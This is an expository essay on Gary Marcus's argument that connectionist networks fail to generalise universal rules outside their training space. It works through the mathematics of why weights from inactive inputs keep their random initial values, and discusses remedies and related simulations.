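# Random initialisation, unseen inputs and Marcus's case against eliminative connectionism

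## What did Marcus argue, and against whom?

Connectionism is the approach in cognitive science that models the mind with artificial neural networks, large collections of simple units that pass numbers to one another. In the 1980s and 1990s, many psychologists hoped that such networks would explain language and reasoning without appealing to rules in the head. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) argued that the networks then in use could not explain them this way. People who learn a rule such as "the output is the same as the input" apply it to things they have never met. When the networks are trained on examples of the same rule, they do not extend it to an item with features that were absent from those examples. In some cases, their output for such an item depends on the random numbers from which training began.

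### Units, weights and training

Each unit in a network has a number called its activation, and each connection between two units has a number called its weight. To calculate a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function, such as a threshold, to the sum. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of a later book by Marcus, gives a small example. Two input units, each either 0 or 1, feed one output unit that switches on when its sum reaches 1. If both weights are 1.0, the output is on when at least one input is on, so the network computes "or". If both weights are 0.5, the output is on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". No choice of weights makes it compute "exclusive or" (one or the other, not both). For functions like that, designers add hidden units, in one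 or more layers between input and output. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer through its own weight, the network is fully connected. The older literature calls it a multilayer perceptron.

A network usually learns its weights through training. Training starts with random initialisation, which gives every weight a random value, and a learning procedure then corrects the weights example by example. Each example pairs an input with the right output, called the target. The procedure measures how far the network's output is from the target and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Hidden units have no targets of their own, so back-propagation, the standard procedure since 1986, works backwards from the output to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. On a computer, a number called the seed determines the random starting values, so two runs on the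 same data with different seeds begin with different weights and may end with different ones.

The designer also decides what the input units stand for. In a one-hot, or localist, encoding, each word or person has its own unit, which is on while all the others are off. In a distributed encoding, each item is a pattern over several units that it shares with other items. One model of English verbs, for example, represents *bid* by activating three units, one for *b* at the beginning, one for *i* in the middle and one for *d* at the end. The choice affects what the network treats as similar. *Cat* is close to *cab* if the units stand for sounds, but to *dog* if they stand for meanings.

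The networks described so far take one input at a time and pass activation forward. The words of a sentence arrive in order, so a network that processes them also has to take the earlier words into account. The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, does this by feeding a copy of its previous hidden state back in at each step.

### The past tense, with and without a rule

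Connectionists wanted to replace the view that the mind manipulates symbols. A symbol stands for an individual or a class, and any operation on the symbol treats all members of the class alike. A variable is a placeholder, such as "verb stem", and the rule for the regular English past tense is an operation that adds *-ed* to whatever fills it. Children who have just learned the invented verb *rick* tend to say *ricked*. On the symbolic account, they temporarily link the placeholder to the new word, a step known as variable binding, and then add *-ed*. The rule applies whether the verb is old or new, and whether or not it resembles any other verb. A computer's copy instruction works in the same way on a string of digits that the machine has never held before.

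*Relations between Variables*, another chapter of Marcus's book, lists what a system needs for this. It must distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, and apply operations to arbitrary instances. It must also extract such relations from examples, which is the requirement the networks have trouble meeting.

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), tried to explain the same behaviour with no rule in the mechanism. Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a combination of sound features. They trained it first on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more and ran through the whole set 190 times. The network did well on the common irregular verbs at first, got worse when many regular verbs were added, and then recovered. Children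 follow a similar course, saying *came*, then *comed* or *camed*, then *came* again. On 86 verbs held back from training, the network produced more than 90 per cent of the sound features correctly. It produced the correct past tense as a strong response for 60 of the 72 regular verbs among them, though for *mail* it produced *membled* as well as *mailed*. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule need not be more than a description of the language, and that a child need not discover that there are rules.

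This founding model's weights began at zero rather than at random values. It had no hidden units, and it learned by a procedure older than back-propagation. Random initialisation came in with the multilayer networks that followed.

Two critics of eliminative connectionism, Pinker and Prince, gave the position its name in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), where they distinguished several ways in which networks might bear on symbolic theories. Eliminative connectionism is the view that networks explain cognition without implementing symbols, variables or rules, so that a symbolic theory is only a rough summary. Implementational connectionism is the view that the brain uses networks to carry out symbol manipulation, much as a computer uses circuits to carry out a program. The program and the circuit diagram are then both exact descriptions, at different levels. Pinker and Prince also allowed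 for an intermediate position, on which the mind processes symbols but theorists must revise their ideas of which symbols and operations it uses to fit the network hardware. They read Rumelhart and McClelland as eliminativists and attacked their past-tense model at length. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won that debate.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), objected on more general grounds. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might well know one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this link between abilities systematicity and argued that it holds for thought as well as for language. Systematicity is to be expected if thoughts consist of parts that recombine, but is unexplained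 if each thought is an unstructured whole. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the psychological level, though they allowed that a network might implement a symbolic mind.

Marcus asked whether the networks could learn an operation over a variable and apply it to any instance. He set aside the broader question of how thoughts are composed.

### Inside and outside the training space

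His argument relies mainly on a distinction between two kinds of new input. Suppose every input is a list of features, each on or off, and call each setting of a feature a feature value. The training space is the set of all inputs made only of feature values that occurred in training, whether or not the inputs themselves occurred.

*Relations between Variables* gives an example with four-digit binary numbers. The learner sees 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself as the correct output. Each of the first three digits is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 in these examples, but the last is always 0. The training space therefore contains the eight even numbers: the four examples, plus 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1100, which are new but use only digit values already seen in each position. All eight odd numbers lie outside it. Given 1111, people answer 1111, whereas a fully connected network trained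 by back-propagation generally outputs 1110.

As Marcus acknowledged, 1110 is not an irrational answer, since the last digit was 0 in every example. He objected that people do not draw that inference, so a model of people should not draw it either. Success is not guaranteed inside the training space either. In these four examples the first and third digits always agree, so the data do not determine which input digit the first output digit should copy.

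Whether an item lies inside the training space depends on how it is encoded. Under a one-hot encoding, any word absent from training lies outside, because its unit was never on during training. The same word may lie inside if it is encoded by its sounds and the training words contain all of those sounds.

The rules that interested Marcus most are universally quantified one-to-one mappings. "Universally quantified" means that the function holds for every item in a class, and "one-to-one" means that each item has its own output. The simplest example is copying, *f*(*x*) = *x*, and another is doubling, *f*(*x*) = 2*x*. Marcus also included the regular past tense and the custom by which a child takes the father's surname. A function that sorts numbers into odd and even is universal but not one-to-one, because it has only two outputs, so a learner can assign a new number to a familiar answer.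 Copying a new item requires an answer that has never been correct before, which the learner can't find from memory or from the item's resemblance to a known category.

### Three models

Marcus tested his case against three influential models, adding that many others would have served as well.

The earliest was the family-tree model in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). This feedforward network covers 24 people in two family trees of identical shape, and 12 relations such as *mother* and *nephew*. The input is a person and a relation, each with its own unit, and the output is whoever has that relation to the person. The trees yield 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, in two runs that began from different random weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Everyone in the test facts had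 also appeared in training, so the test stayed within the training space. Somebody from a third family would need a new unit. A person who hears that Cain's sibling is Abel concludes at once that Abel's sibling is Cain, but on Marcus's analysis the network would not generalise this way to two new people.

James McClelland's balance-beam model, from *Parallel distributed processing* (1989), concerns a task in which developmental psychologists ask children to predict which side of a loaded beam will go down. The beam has five pegs on each side, and a peg can hold one to five weights. The network has 20 input units, one for each number of weights and each distance on each side, along with four hidden units and two output units. According to Marcus, McClelland trained it on all 625 possible problems. A sixth weight or a sixth peg would again require a new unit. The difficulty arises even though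 the encoding is already distributed, with four input units active for any one problem.

Elman's sentence-prediction model is a simple recurrent network with a one-hot encoding of words. It was trained to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar of 23 words. It learned to plausibly continue even strings like "boys who chase dogs", which linguists had used to argue that statistical models could never handle grammar. The model was the most important of the three for Marcus because at least one philosopher took it to suggest that the mind might manage without special machinery for variable binding. He pointed to sentences in which a later word must repeat an earlier one, as in "a rose is a rose". The network can learn this pattern for words in its training set, but the pattern does not carry over to a new word, which is represented by a new unit.

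### The argument

Marcus set out his case in a series of steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. People extend universal rules to arbitrary new items, in grammar and in reasoning.
2. A mind with symbols, variables and operations over variables would do this as a matter of course.
3. Eliminative connectionism denies that the mind has this machinery.
4. The current eliminative models turn input patterns into output patterns through weights trained by back-propagation or a close relative of it.
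5. To extend a universal rule to arbitrary new items, these models would have to generalise outside the training space.
6. They cannot do so.
7. Therefore they cannot explain the parts of cognition in which people extend universal rules freely.

The second and third steps mostly describe the two parties. The weight falls on the first, fifth and sixth.

The first is an empirical claim about people, for which Marcus cited informal tests on adults and experiments with infants. Rumelhart and McClelland had already challenged claims of this kind. They noted that young schoolchildren in Jean Berko's classic study of invented verbs (1958) produced the regular past tense only 51 per cent of the time. That is a fair point about children's performance, but it doesn't explain what produces their correct answers.

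The fifth step depends on the encoding, so a defender of the networks could challenge it there. If some set of features covered every possible word, and all of those features occurred in training, no word would fall outside the training space. Marcus conceded that this might work for reading aloud, but he rejected it as a general remedy, arguing that realistic new items introduce untrained features, as the sixth weight on the beam does. He added that if success depended on a careful choice of features, the explanation would lie in the features rather than the network.

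He also objected that distributed encodings can be ambiguous when a network must give several answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. When asked for Penny's children, the network should switch on all four units to answer "Arthur and Victoria", but the same four units also stand for "Penny and Mike".

The sixth step depends on what Marcus called training independence. Back-propagation trains the weights leaving different input units separately, and does the same for the weights entering different output units. What the network learns about one word's unit therefore does not transfer to another's, and more examples of the same kind do not help. Marcus wrote that a network could master "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

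### What Marcus granted

The claim is about what a network learns. A fully connected network can copy every digit if the weights link each input unit to its own output unit and the other weights are set to zero, but training on even numbers does not lead to those weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 argument was instead about representation: networks without hidden units cannot represent "exclusive or" under any weights. Marcus's claim also weakens a common reply, that multilayer networks can approximate virtually any function. The proofs show that suitable weights exist in some network for each function, but not that training a given network on limited examples will produce them.

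Marcus also accepted that the networks can often generalise inside the training space, depending on the function and on details such as the number of hidden units. He thought they might be good models of motor control, memory and skill learning.

Marcus also exempted networks that implement variables. Several existed by 1998, including some that bind an instance to a variable by making the units for both fire in the same rhythm. The simplest such network has one input unit connected to one output unit by a weight of 1.0, and the output unit passes on the sum it receives unchanged. The network therefore reproduces any number it is given, including numbers that never occurred in training. Marcus regarded this as another form of a computer's copy instruction.

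Marcus denied that his thesis was a tautology, though a sceptic may suspect that it is, since any network that succeeds can be reclassified as symbolic. His criterion was that a network implements a symbolic procedure if its predictions and intermediate states map systematically onto those of the procedure. This is easy to check for a network with two units and one weight, but much harder for a large one. Marcus admitted that one can never run through all the possible mappings to show that none applies.

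Near the end of the paper, Marcus wrote that only a system innately equipped with the machinery of symbol manipulation can extend universals. This is his strongest claim, and it goes further than the seven steps, which support a conclusion only about networks of a certain design trained in a certain way. He allowed that some other learning algorithm might succeed, though he saw no evidence of one that did not presuppose variables.

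Random starting weights play a limited part in Marcus's argument, which depends only on the network's answer differing from the human one. When he gave Elman's network the fragment "a blicket is a", the word it favoured, if any, varied with the initial weights. On the binary numbers the error was far more uniform, as the network put a final 0 where people put a 1. Random initialisation explains why two networks with the same design and the same data can give different wrong answers, but the failure does not depend on it. If the weights leaving an untrained input unit had all started at zero and stayed there, switching that unit on would have no effect on the output, and the network would still not copy the new item.

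## Why do some weights keep their random starting values?

Back-propagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from. If that activation is 0 in every training example, the weight never changes, so it still has its random starting value when training ends. This follows from a little calculus, which also explains why learning to produce one output correctly doesn't help a network produce another.

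### The update rule

Consider one weight *w*, leading from a unit with activation *a* to an output unit. Call the weighted sum that the output unit receives *s*, the fixed function applied to it *f*, and the resulting output *o*. If the target is *t*, the usual measure of error is ½(*t* − *o*)², added up over all the output units. Raising *w* by a small amount raises *s* by *a* times as much, and this changes *o* by a further factor of *f*′(*s*), the slope of the function at that point. As *w* rises, the error therefore falls at the rate (*t* − *o*) × *f*′(*s*) × *a*. Gradient descent, the method by which these networks learn, moves each weight by a small multiple of that rate:

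change in *w* = learning rate × error signal × *a*

The error signal is (*t* − *o*) × *f*′(*s*), and the learning rate is a small number that the designer chooses. In the networks of the 1980s and 1990s, *f* was usually the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is *o*(1 − *o*), so the error signal becomes (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*), as in Marcus's version of the rule.

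If the sending unit's activation, *a*, is 0, the weight does not change, however large the error. This is also true one layer down. Back-propagation computes a hidden unit's error signal from those of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, but the weight change is still multiplied by the sending unit's activation. If an input unit is 0 throughout training, its outgoing weights therefore keep their random starting values.

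Marcus called this property input independence, although the name is broader than the result. The result is exact for a unit that is always 0, but input units that are active together affect each other's weights, because each contributes to the output *o* and so to their shared error signal. Marcus suspected that training also treats an input separately if it does not help to predict the output, alone or in combination with others, but he described this as unproven.

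Output independence comes from the other factors. The rule for a weight into one output unit contains that unit's own target and output, but no other unit's target. Without a hidden layer, a network with ten outputs is therefore equivalent to ten separate networks with the same inputs. Hidden units link the outputs, since their error signals combine the errors of all the outputs. *Relations between Variables* acknowledges this link but argues that it is too weak to help, because however useful the hidden units become, they act as a new set of inputs, and each output unit still has to learn its own weights from them. The argument is informal but strong for an output whose target never varied, because every correction to its incoming weights pushed the output towards the same value.

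Both properties also occur outside back-propagation. The older Hebbian rule changes a weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends, so the weights leaving a silent input unit, whose activation is 0, keep their starting values. Many current networks use a softmax output layer, which makes the outputs add up to 1. Each output's error signal then depends on the activity of the others, but the weights leaving a silent input still do not change.

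### A worked example with three digits

One example is a network with three input units, three output units and no hidden layer, in which each output is the weighted sum of the inputs. The slope of *f* is then 1, and the error signal is *t* − *o*. The task is to copy three-digit binary numbers, and the training examples are the four that end in 0: 000, 010, 100 and 110.

Suppose the weights into the third output unit start at 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. For the input 110, the output is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The target is 0, so the error signal is −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights from the first two inputs each change by 0.1 × (−0.2) × 1 = −0.02, to 0.38 and −0.22. The weight from the third input changes by 0.1 × (−0.2) × 0 = 0. After many passes through the four examples, the first two weights have gone to 0, and the third is still 0.1.

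The other two output units learn in the same way, each ending with a weight of 1 from its own digit and 0 from the other trained digit. Write *p*, *q* and *r* for the weights that lead from the third input to the first, second and third outputs. After training, the network computes:

first output = first digit + *p* × third digit

second output = second digit + *q* × third digit

third output = *r* × third digit

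Copying requires *p* = 0, *q* = 0 and *r* = 1, but all three still have their random starting values. Suppose seed A gave *p* = 0.2, *q* = −0.3 and *r* = 0.1, and seed B gave *p* = −0.6, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8. If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, the two networks answer the odd numbers as follows.

| Input | Outputs, seed A | Answer | Outputs, seed B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 000 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.8 | 001 |
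| 011 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 010 | −0.6, 1.1, 0.8 | 011 |
| 101 | 1.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 100 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 | 001 |
| 111 | 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 110 | 0.4, 1.1, 0.8 | 011 |

Both networks copy the four training examples perfectly, so their training errors give no reason to prefer either. On the four odd numbers, seed A always gets the last digit wrong, while seed B gets it right only because *r* happened to start above 0.5. Seed B still copies only two of the four in full, because its untrained weight *p*, at −0.6, wipes out the first digit whenever it is 1, even though the network had learned to copy that digit.

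The chance of a lucky draw depends on the size of the starting weights. If they come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, *r* exceeds 0.5 in about 16 per cent of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it almost never does.

### Untrained inputs and outputs trained to stay off

The error in this example has two causes, which discussions of Marcus's argument can easily confuse. The weights leaving the third input are untrained, so the answer varies with the seed. The third output unit also had a target of 0 in every training example. This second cause is hard to notice in the network above because a weighted sum can reach a target of 0 exactly, at which point the error signal is 0 and learning stops. Nothing holds the output at 0 when the third input comes on, so the random *r* determines the answer.

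Logistic outputs behave differently, especially if each has a bias, an adjustable number added to the unit's sum whatever the input. A bias works like a weight from a unit that is always on, so it changes with every example. A logistic output can get close to 0 but never reach it, so if the target is always 0, the error signal is always negative and every example lowers the bias a little further. On the input 000, only the bias can lower the output, and it is about −4.6 by the time the output has fallen to 0.01.

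When only the third input is on (001), the sum is −4.6 + *r*, which gives an output of about 0.01 with seed A and 0.02 with seed B. To turn the unit on, *r* would have to start above 4.6, which is more than nine standard deviations from the mean if the standard deviation is 0.5. Both networks now give the wrong last digit, including seed B's, which was right by chance before.

The other digits also become steadier. The first output unit needs a sum of about 4.6 to produce an output of 0.99 when the first digit is 1. Seed B's *p* of −0.6 lowers the sum to 4.0, but the output falls only to 0.98. After long training, such a network outputs 110 when given 111 for nearly every seed, which fits the uniform error in Marcus's simulations.

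Either cause can also occur without the other. If the input to Hinton's family-tree network is a newcomer whose mother is already in the tree, the correct output unit has been on in training, and the problem is the newcomer's untrained input weights. If the input is familiar and the newcomer is the answer, the input weights have been trained, but the correct output unit has only learned to stay off. Marcus's sentence "a blicket is a" has both problems. The output unit for *blicket* has learned to stay off, so the network does not give the right word. The untrained weights leaving the *blicket* input influence which wrong word it gives, if any.

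### Inputs outside the span of the data

A silent input unit is the simplest case of a more general effect. Let *X* be a table with one training input in each row, *y* the list of targets for one output, and *w*₀ the list of starting weights into that output. Each example changes the weights by its error times its input. Every change is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and the set of all such sums is the span of the data. Gradient descent can move the weights only within this span, so their components at right angles to it keep their starting values.

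If the training examples do not contradict one another and training continues until the error is zero, the prediction for a new input *x* is

*x* · *X*⁺*y* + *x* · (*I* − *X*⁺*X*)*w*₀

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X*, and of all the sets of weights that fit the training data, *X*⁺*y* has the smallest sum of squares. Multiplying by *X*⁺*X* keeps only the part of a list that lies inside the span, while *I* leaves a list unchanged, so *I* − *X*⁺*X* keeps only the part outside. The first term depends on the data and is the same for every seed. The second term is the dot product of the starting weights and the part of *x* outside the span. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, derive both terms and point out that gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights.

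In the three-digit example, the span contains every list whose third entry is 0. The input 111 splits into 110, which is in the span, and 001, which is outside it. For the third output, the data term is 0 and the remaining term is *r*, as before.

An input can lie inside Marcus's training space, meaning that each of its feature values occurred in training, but outside the span of the training examples. In his four-digit example, the first and third digits always agree during training. Training therefore makes the weights from those two digits to the first output sum to 1, but leaves the difference between them at its starting value. Given 1000, which is inside the training space, the linear network's first output is ½ plus half that difference. With a cut-off at ½, the answer depends on the seed and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Marcus noted that the training space includes inputs that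 are not combinations of the training examples, but he did not connect this to the starting weights.

How much of a network stays at its starting values depends on how much data there is. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) studied a linear network trained on random inputs, with targets produced by a second, "teacher" network with random weights. They call the directions in weight space where no learning occurs the frozen subspace. With half as many examples as weights, half of the directions are frozen. If the targets also contain little noise, starting with weights as large as the teacher's roughly doubles the error on new inputs compared with starting at zero. The effect of the starting weights disappears once the examples outnumber the weights, but only because random inputs together vary in every direction. If a network is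 trained only on even numbers written in binary, the last digit is always 0, so the weights from that digit keep their starting values even after a million examples.

### Very wide networks

The linear formula doesn't apply directly to a network with hidden layers, because the output is no longer a weighted sum of the inputs. A similar formula does hold when the hidden layers are very wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that training such a network amounts to a much simpler procedure, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what the network computes at each moment of training. For squared error, once training has finished, the output for a new input *x* is

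*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ (*y* − *f*₀(*X*))

Here *f*₀ is the function that the network computes with its random weights, before any training. Its output for the new input is *f*₀(*x*), and *f*₀(*X*) lists its outputs for the training inputs. The difference *y* − *f*₀(*X*) lists the full correction that training has to make on each example. The neural tangent kernel *K* measures how far a small training step on one input moves the output for another. *K*(*x*, *X*) lists these values between the new input and each training example, and the corrections carry over to the new input in proportion to them. The inverse *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ adjusts for overlap between training examples, so that two nearly identical examples do not count twice.

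Suppose there is one training example, with target 1, and the kernel is 1 between the example and itself and 0.5 between the example and a new input. With one seed, the network initially outputs 0.3 for the example and −0.2 for the new input. After training, its output for the new input is −0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.15. With another seed, the initial outputs are −0.1 and 0.4, and the output for the new input after training is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.95. Both networks now output exactly 1 for the training example. If the kernel between the two inputs had been 0, training would not have changed either network's output for the new input.

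The formula relies on the weights moving very little. In a narrow network, the kernel is random and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers widen, the kernel converges to a function that is the same for every seed and stays constant throughout training. When Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, the relative change in the input and output weights shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width, and the relative change in the weights between them shrank faster. In a very wide network, nearly every weight therefore ends up close to its random starting value, including the weights that training adjusts. The output still changes because a great many tiny adjustments add up. A weight leaving a silent input unit, however, does not move at all, whatever the width.

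Regrouping the terms separates the data from the seed:

*f*(*x*) = *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *y* + [*f*₀(*x*) − *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *f*₀(*X*)]

In the limit of infinite width, the first part is the same for every seed. The part in square brackets is what remains of the random starting function. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, interpret it as the error the network would make if it started from zero and had to learn *f*₀ from its values at the training inputs. They prove that if *f*₀ averages to zero over seeds, this remainder adds its average square to the error the network would have made without it. More training data shrink this added error if they constrain the function where it is tested.

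The regrouped formula also separates the two causes of error. If an output's target was 0 in every example, *y* is a list of zeros, and the first part of the formula is 0 for every input. All seeds therefore share the trained answer, 0, and the random remainder makes the outputs of individual networks vary around it.

The formula has matched experiments well. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on 400 Boston house prices and found that the formula closely predicted its outputs for the other 106. Lee and colleagues report good agreement for networks of practical size, though they mention an argument by Chizat and others that infinitely wide networks may be too simple a model of real ones. The formula does not cover networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for choosing between categories. Cross-entropy error approaches zero only as the weights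 grow without limit, so they may not stay near their starting values.

### Removing the dependence on the seed

The simplest remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Training on the examples keeps restoring the weights it can change, but nothing restores a weight that leaves a silent unit. If each step removes a thousandth of its value, a starting weight of 0.8 falls to about 0.005 after 5,000 steps. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes a procedure that likewise decays the weights in the frozen directions. In deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but no nonlinear function, this procedure gave the same test error whatever the size of the starting weights, whereas under ordinary gradient descent larger starting weights gave a larger error.

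In the three-digit example, decay moves *p*, *q* and *r* towards 0. This is an improvement for seed B, which no longer loses its first digit. But *r* needed to be 1, so every seed now gives the same wrong output, 110, for the input 111.

Starting the weights at zero has the same effect without the wait. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes that gradient descent from an arbitrary start leads to an arbitrary solution, but that it finds the smallest weights that fit the data if it starts inside the data's span. Zero lies in that span, so a network without hidden layers doesn't need random starting weights.

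Starting all the weights at zero no longer works once a network has a hidden layer. A hidden unit's error signal has the unit's outgoing weights as a factor, and the change in those weights has the unit's activation as a factor. If all the weights in a linear network are zero, both factors are zero and the weights never change, as *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) points out. Giving all the hidden units the same nonzero weights does not help much either, because they would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. Multilayer networks therefore need random starting values or some other way of making the hidden units differ.

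Small random values are a compromise. Advani and Saxe again found a frozen subspace in deep linear networks, and they recommend small starting weights when data are scarce. However, a network that starts close to zero learns very slowly at first. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) shows that controlling the first layer can be enough. If the weights leaving the inputs start inside the span of the data, and the next layer does not start at zero, gradient descent on a linear network with one hidden layer finds the smallest solution. In the three-digit example, this would mean setting the weights from the last digit to 0 and leaving the rest random. This method requires knowing in advance which directions the data will leave out.

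Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that cancels the starting function without shrinking the weights. They make two copies of a network with identical random weights and use the difference between their outputs, multiplied by √2/2, as the answer. The difference is 0 for every input at the start, and the multiplier keeps the kernel the same as for a single network. This made the test error on the house prices much smaller. It also helped a network with four hidden layers trained on handwritten digits with cross-entropy, raising its test accuracy above 90 per cent after one pass through the data. Their theory does not strictly apply to that case. The method reduces the dependence on the seed but does not remove it, because the kernel of a network of ordinary width still varies from seed to seed.

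Another option is to train many networks from different seeds and average their outputs. According to Lee and colleagues, the outputs of very wide networks follow a normal distribution over seeds, with a mean equal to the part of the formula that depends only on the data. Averaging ten networks reduces the random scatter by a factor of about three but doesn't change the mean. For an output trained only on zeros, the mean is 0, so averaging produces the wrong last digit more consistently. Agreement between seeds is poor evidence that the networks have learned the rule, since they may all have learned the same exception to it.

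### Coding digits as −1 and +1

All these remedies leave the last digit at 0. The argument for input independence needs the digit's value in training to be exactly 0, so that it cancels the weight update. If the code is instead −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1, a digit that never varies in training is still active in every example, and its weights do change. *Relations between Variables* extends Marcus's claim to this code, but concedes that the mathematics is harder and that the support is empirical. In Marcus's experience, a network whose input was stuck at one value learned only to hold the output at that value.

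This does not hold for the small linear network. The four training inputs are now (−1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, −1). They span all three dimensions, so no direction keeps its random starting value. The only weights that make the third output −1 for all four inputs are 0, 0 and 1. Given (+1, +1, +1), the network therefore correctly outputs +1 in the last place. It copies every odd number, for every seed, although the odd numbers lie outside the training space.

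This success depends on the third output having no bias. If it has one, the bias and the third input are both constant in training, so either could produce the constant target. Starting from zero, gradient descent uses both equally, reaching a weight of ½ from the third input and a bias of −½. When the third digit switches to +1, the two cancel and the output is 0, halfway between the two possible answers. From a random start, the output for +1 is the sum of the starting weight and the starting bias, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

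Marcus's claim was about networks with hidden layers, and the kernel formula gives the average output of very wide ones. Suppose the network trains on every string that ends in −1. Let *S* be the average kernel value between two strings that agree in the last digit, and *D* the average between two that differ in it. Averaged over seeds, the last output for a string ending in +1 is then −*D*/*S*. In the linear network without a bias, *D* is −*S*, so the output is +1. With a bias, *D* is 0, so the output is 0. Hidden units make strings with many digits in common count as similar even when the last digit differs, which tends to make *D* positive. For ten digits and one wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and output 0 otherwise, with no biases, −*D*/*S* is about −0.57. This is on the −1 side, as Marcus reported. The weights from the last digit did move in this network,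 but the new string's similarity to the training strings outweighed the effect of that change.

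## What did Marcus's simulations show, and how did Elman reply?

For his even/odd task, Marcus used a fully connected network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, so each digit of a binary number had its own input and output unit. In one condition, he trained the network to copy all 1,024 ten-digit numbers, which it readily learned. In the other, he trained it on the 512 even numbers and tested it on odd ones. When given ten 1s, it output nine 1s and a 0.

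Training on all 1,024 numbers is a useful control, although it leaves nothing new to test. It shows that ten hidden units are enough to copy every digit, and that back-propagation finds suitable weights when the examples include odd numbers. The network therefore fails because odd numbers are missing from its training examples, not because it is too small. Marcus also varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, and the network still did not copy odd numbers. He does not say how many networks he trained, or how often they got the first nine digits right.

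*Relations between Variables* is no more exact about the four-digit version, where the network "generally" answered 1111 with 1110. That leaves room for runs in which another digit also went wrong, as happened with seed B in the three-digit example, but the book gives no count. (A sentence on page 45 has the last digit as always 1 in training. The book's table of examples, where it is always 0, is right.)

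The book's diagram of this network shows only three hidden units. If the diagram is literal, no set of weights would let the network copy all 16 four-digit numbers. The three hidden activations define a point in space, and each of the four output units is on or off depending on which side of a plane the point is on. Four planes divide space into at most 15 regions, and the network needs 16, one for each number. The diagram may be simplified, but the ten-digit experiment, which has a control, is the safer evidence.

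### "A blicket is a"

The claim that a network's answer can depend on the random draw comes from a different experiment. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". The network had 13 input units, 13 output units, 40 hidden units and 40 context units, which hold a copy of the previous hidden state. When he presented "a blicket is a", the output unit for *blicket* did not come on. In some runs the network activated another word, such as *rose* or *tulip*, and in others it activated no word strongly. Which word it favoured, if any, "strongly depends on the set of random weights that are initially assigned".

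Marcus gives no figures with that sentence for the number of runs, the frequency of each outcome or the level of activation that counted as strong. He also does not say whether the order of the sentences varied between runs, which could also affect the result. The dependence on the starting weights is credible, because the weights leaving the *blicket* unit never changed. But a reader cannot tell whether the network chose a wrong word in a few runs or in most.

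Repeating a simulation with different starting weights can change the conclusion drawn from it. In *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*, Vilcu and Hadley rebuilt a later model for which Elman had reported success, using similar data and 64 sets of starting weights. They made their success criterion lenient enough for Elman's published result to pass, but only 23 of the 64 networks met it.

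Marcus reports two related failures more briefly. A simple recurrent network trained on exchanges such as "John loves Mary. Who loves Mary? John does" could not answer questions about a new person. In unpublished work with Frank Hong, he looked at letter strings that follow a fixed pattern, such as GFFFQLLL. People who have learned one set of strings find it easier to learn another set with the same pattern but different letters. A network with one unit per letter did not show this benefit.

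### Practice with every digit

People come to these tasks with years of experience with digits and letters, but the network had never been trained on a number ending in 1. Marcus therefore first trained the ten-digit network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and checked that it copied the last digit correctly. He then trained the same network to reverse strings, so that 11010 would become 01011, but only on even numbers. It did not reverse the odd numbers correctly.

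Random starting values cannot directly explain this failure, because the copying stage had trained every weight. During the reversal stage, the weights leaving the last digit stayed fixed at the values they had learned during copying. A more likely cause is the first output unit, which learned to stay off because reversing an even number always puts a 0 at the front. Marcus doesn't report the wrong answers, but on this account the network would put a 0 at the front where a person would put a 1.

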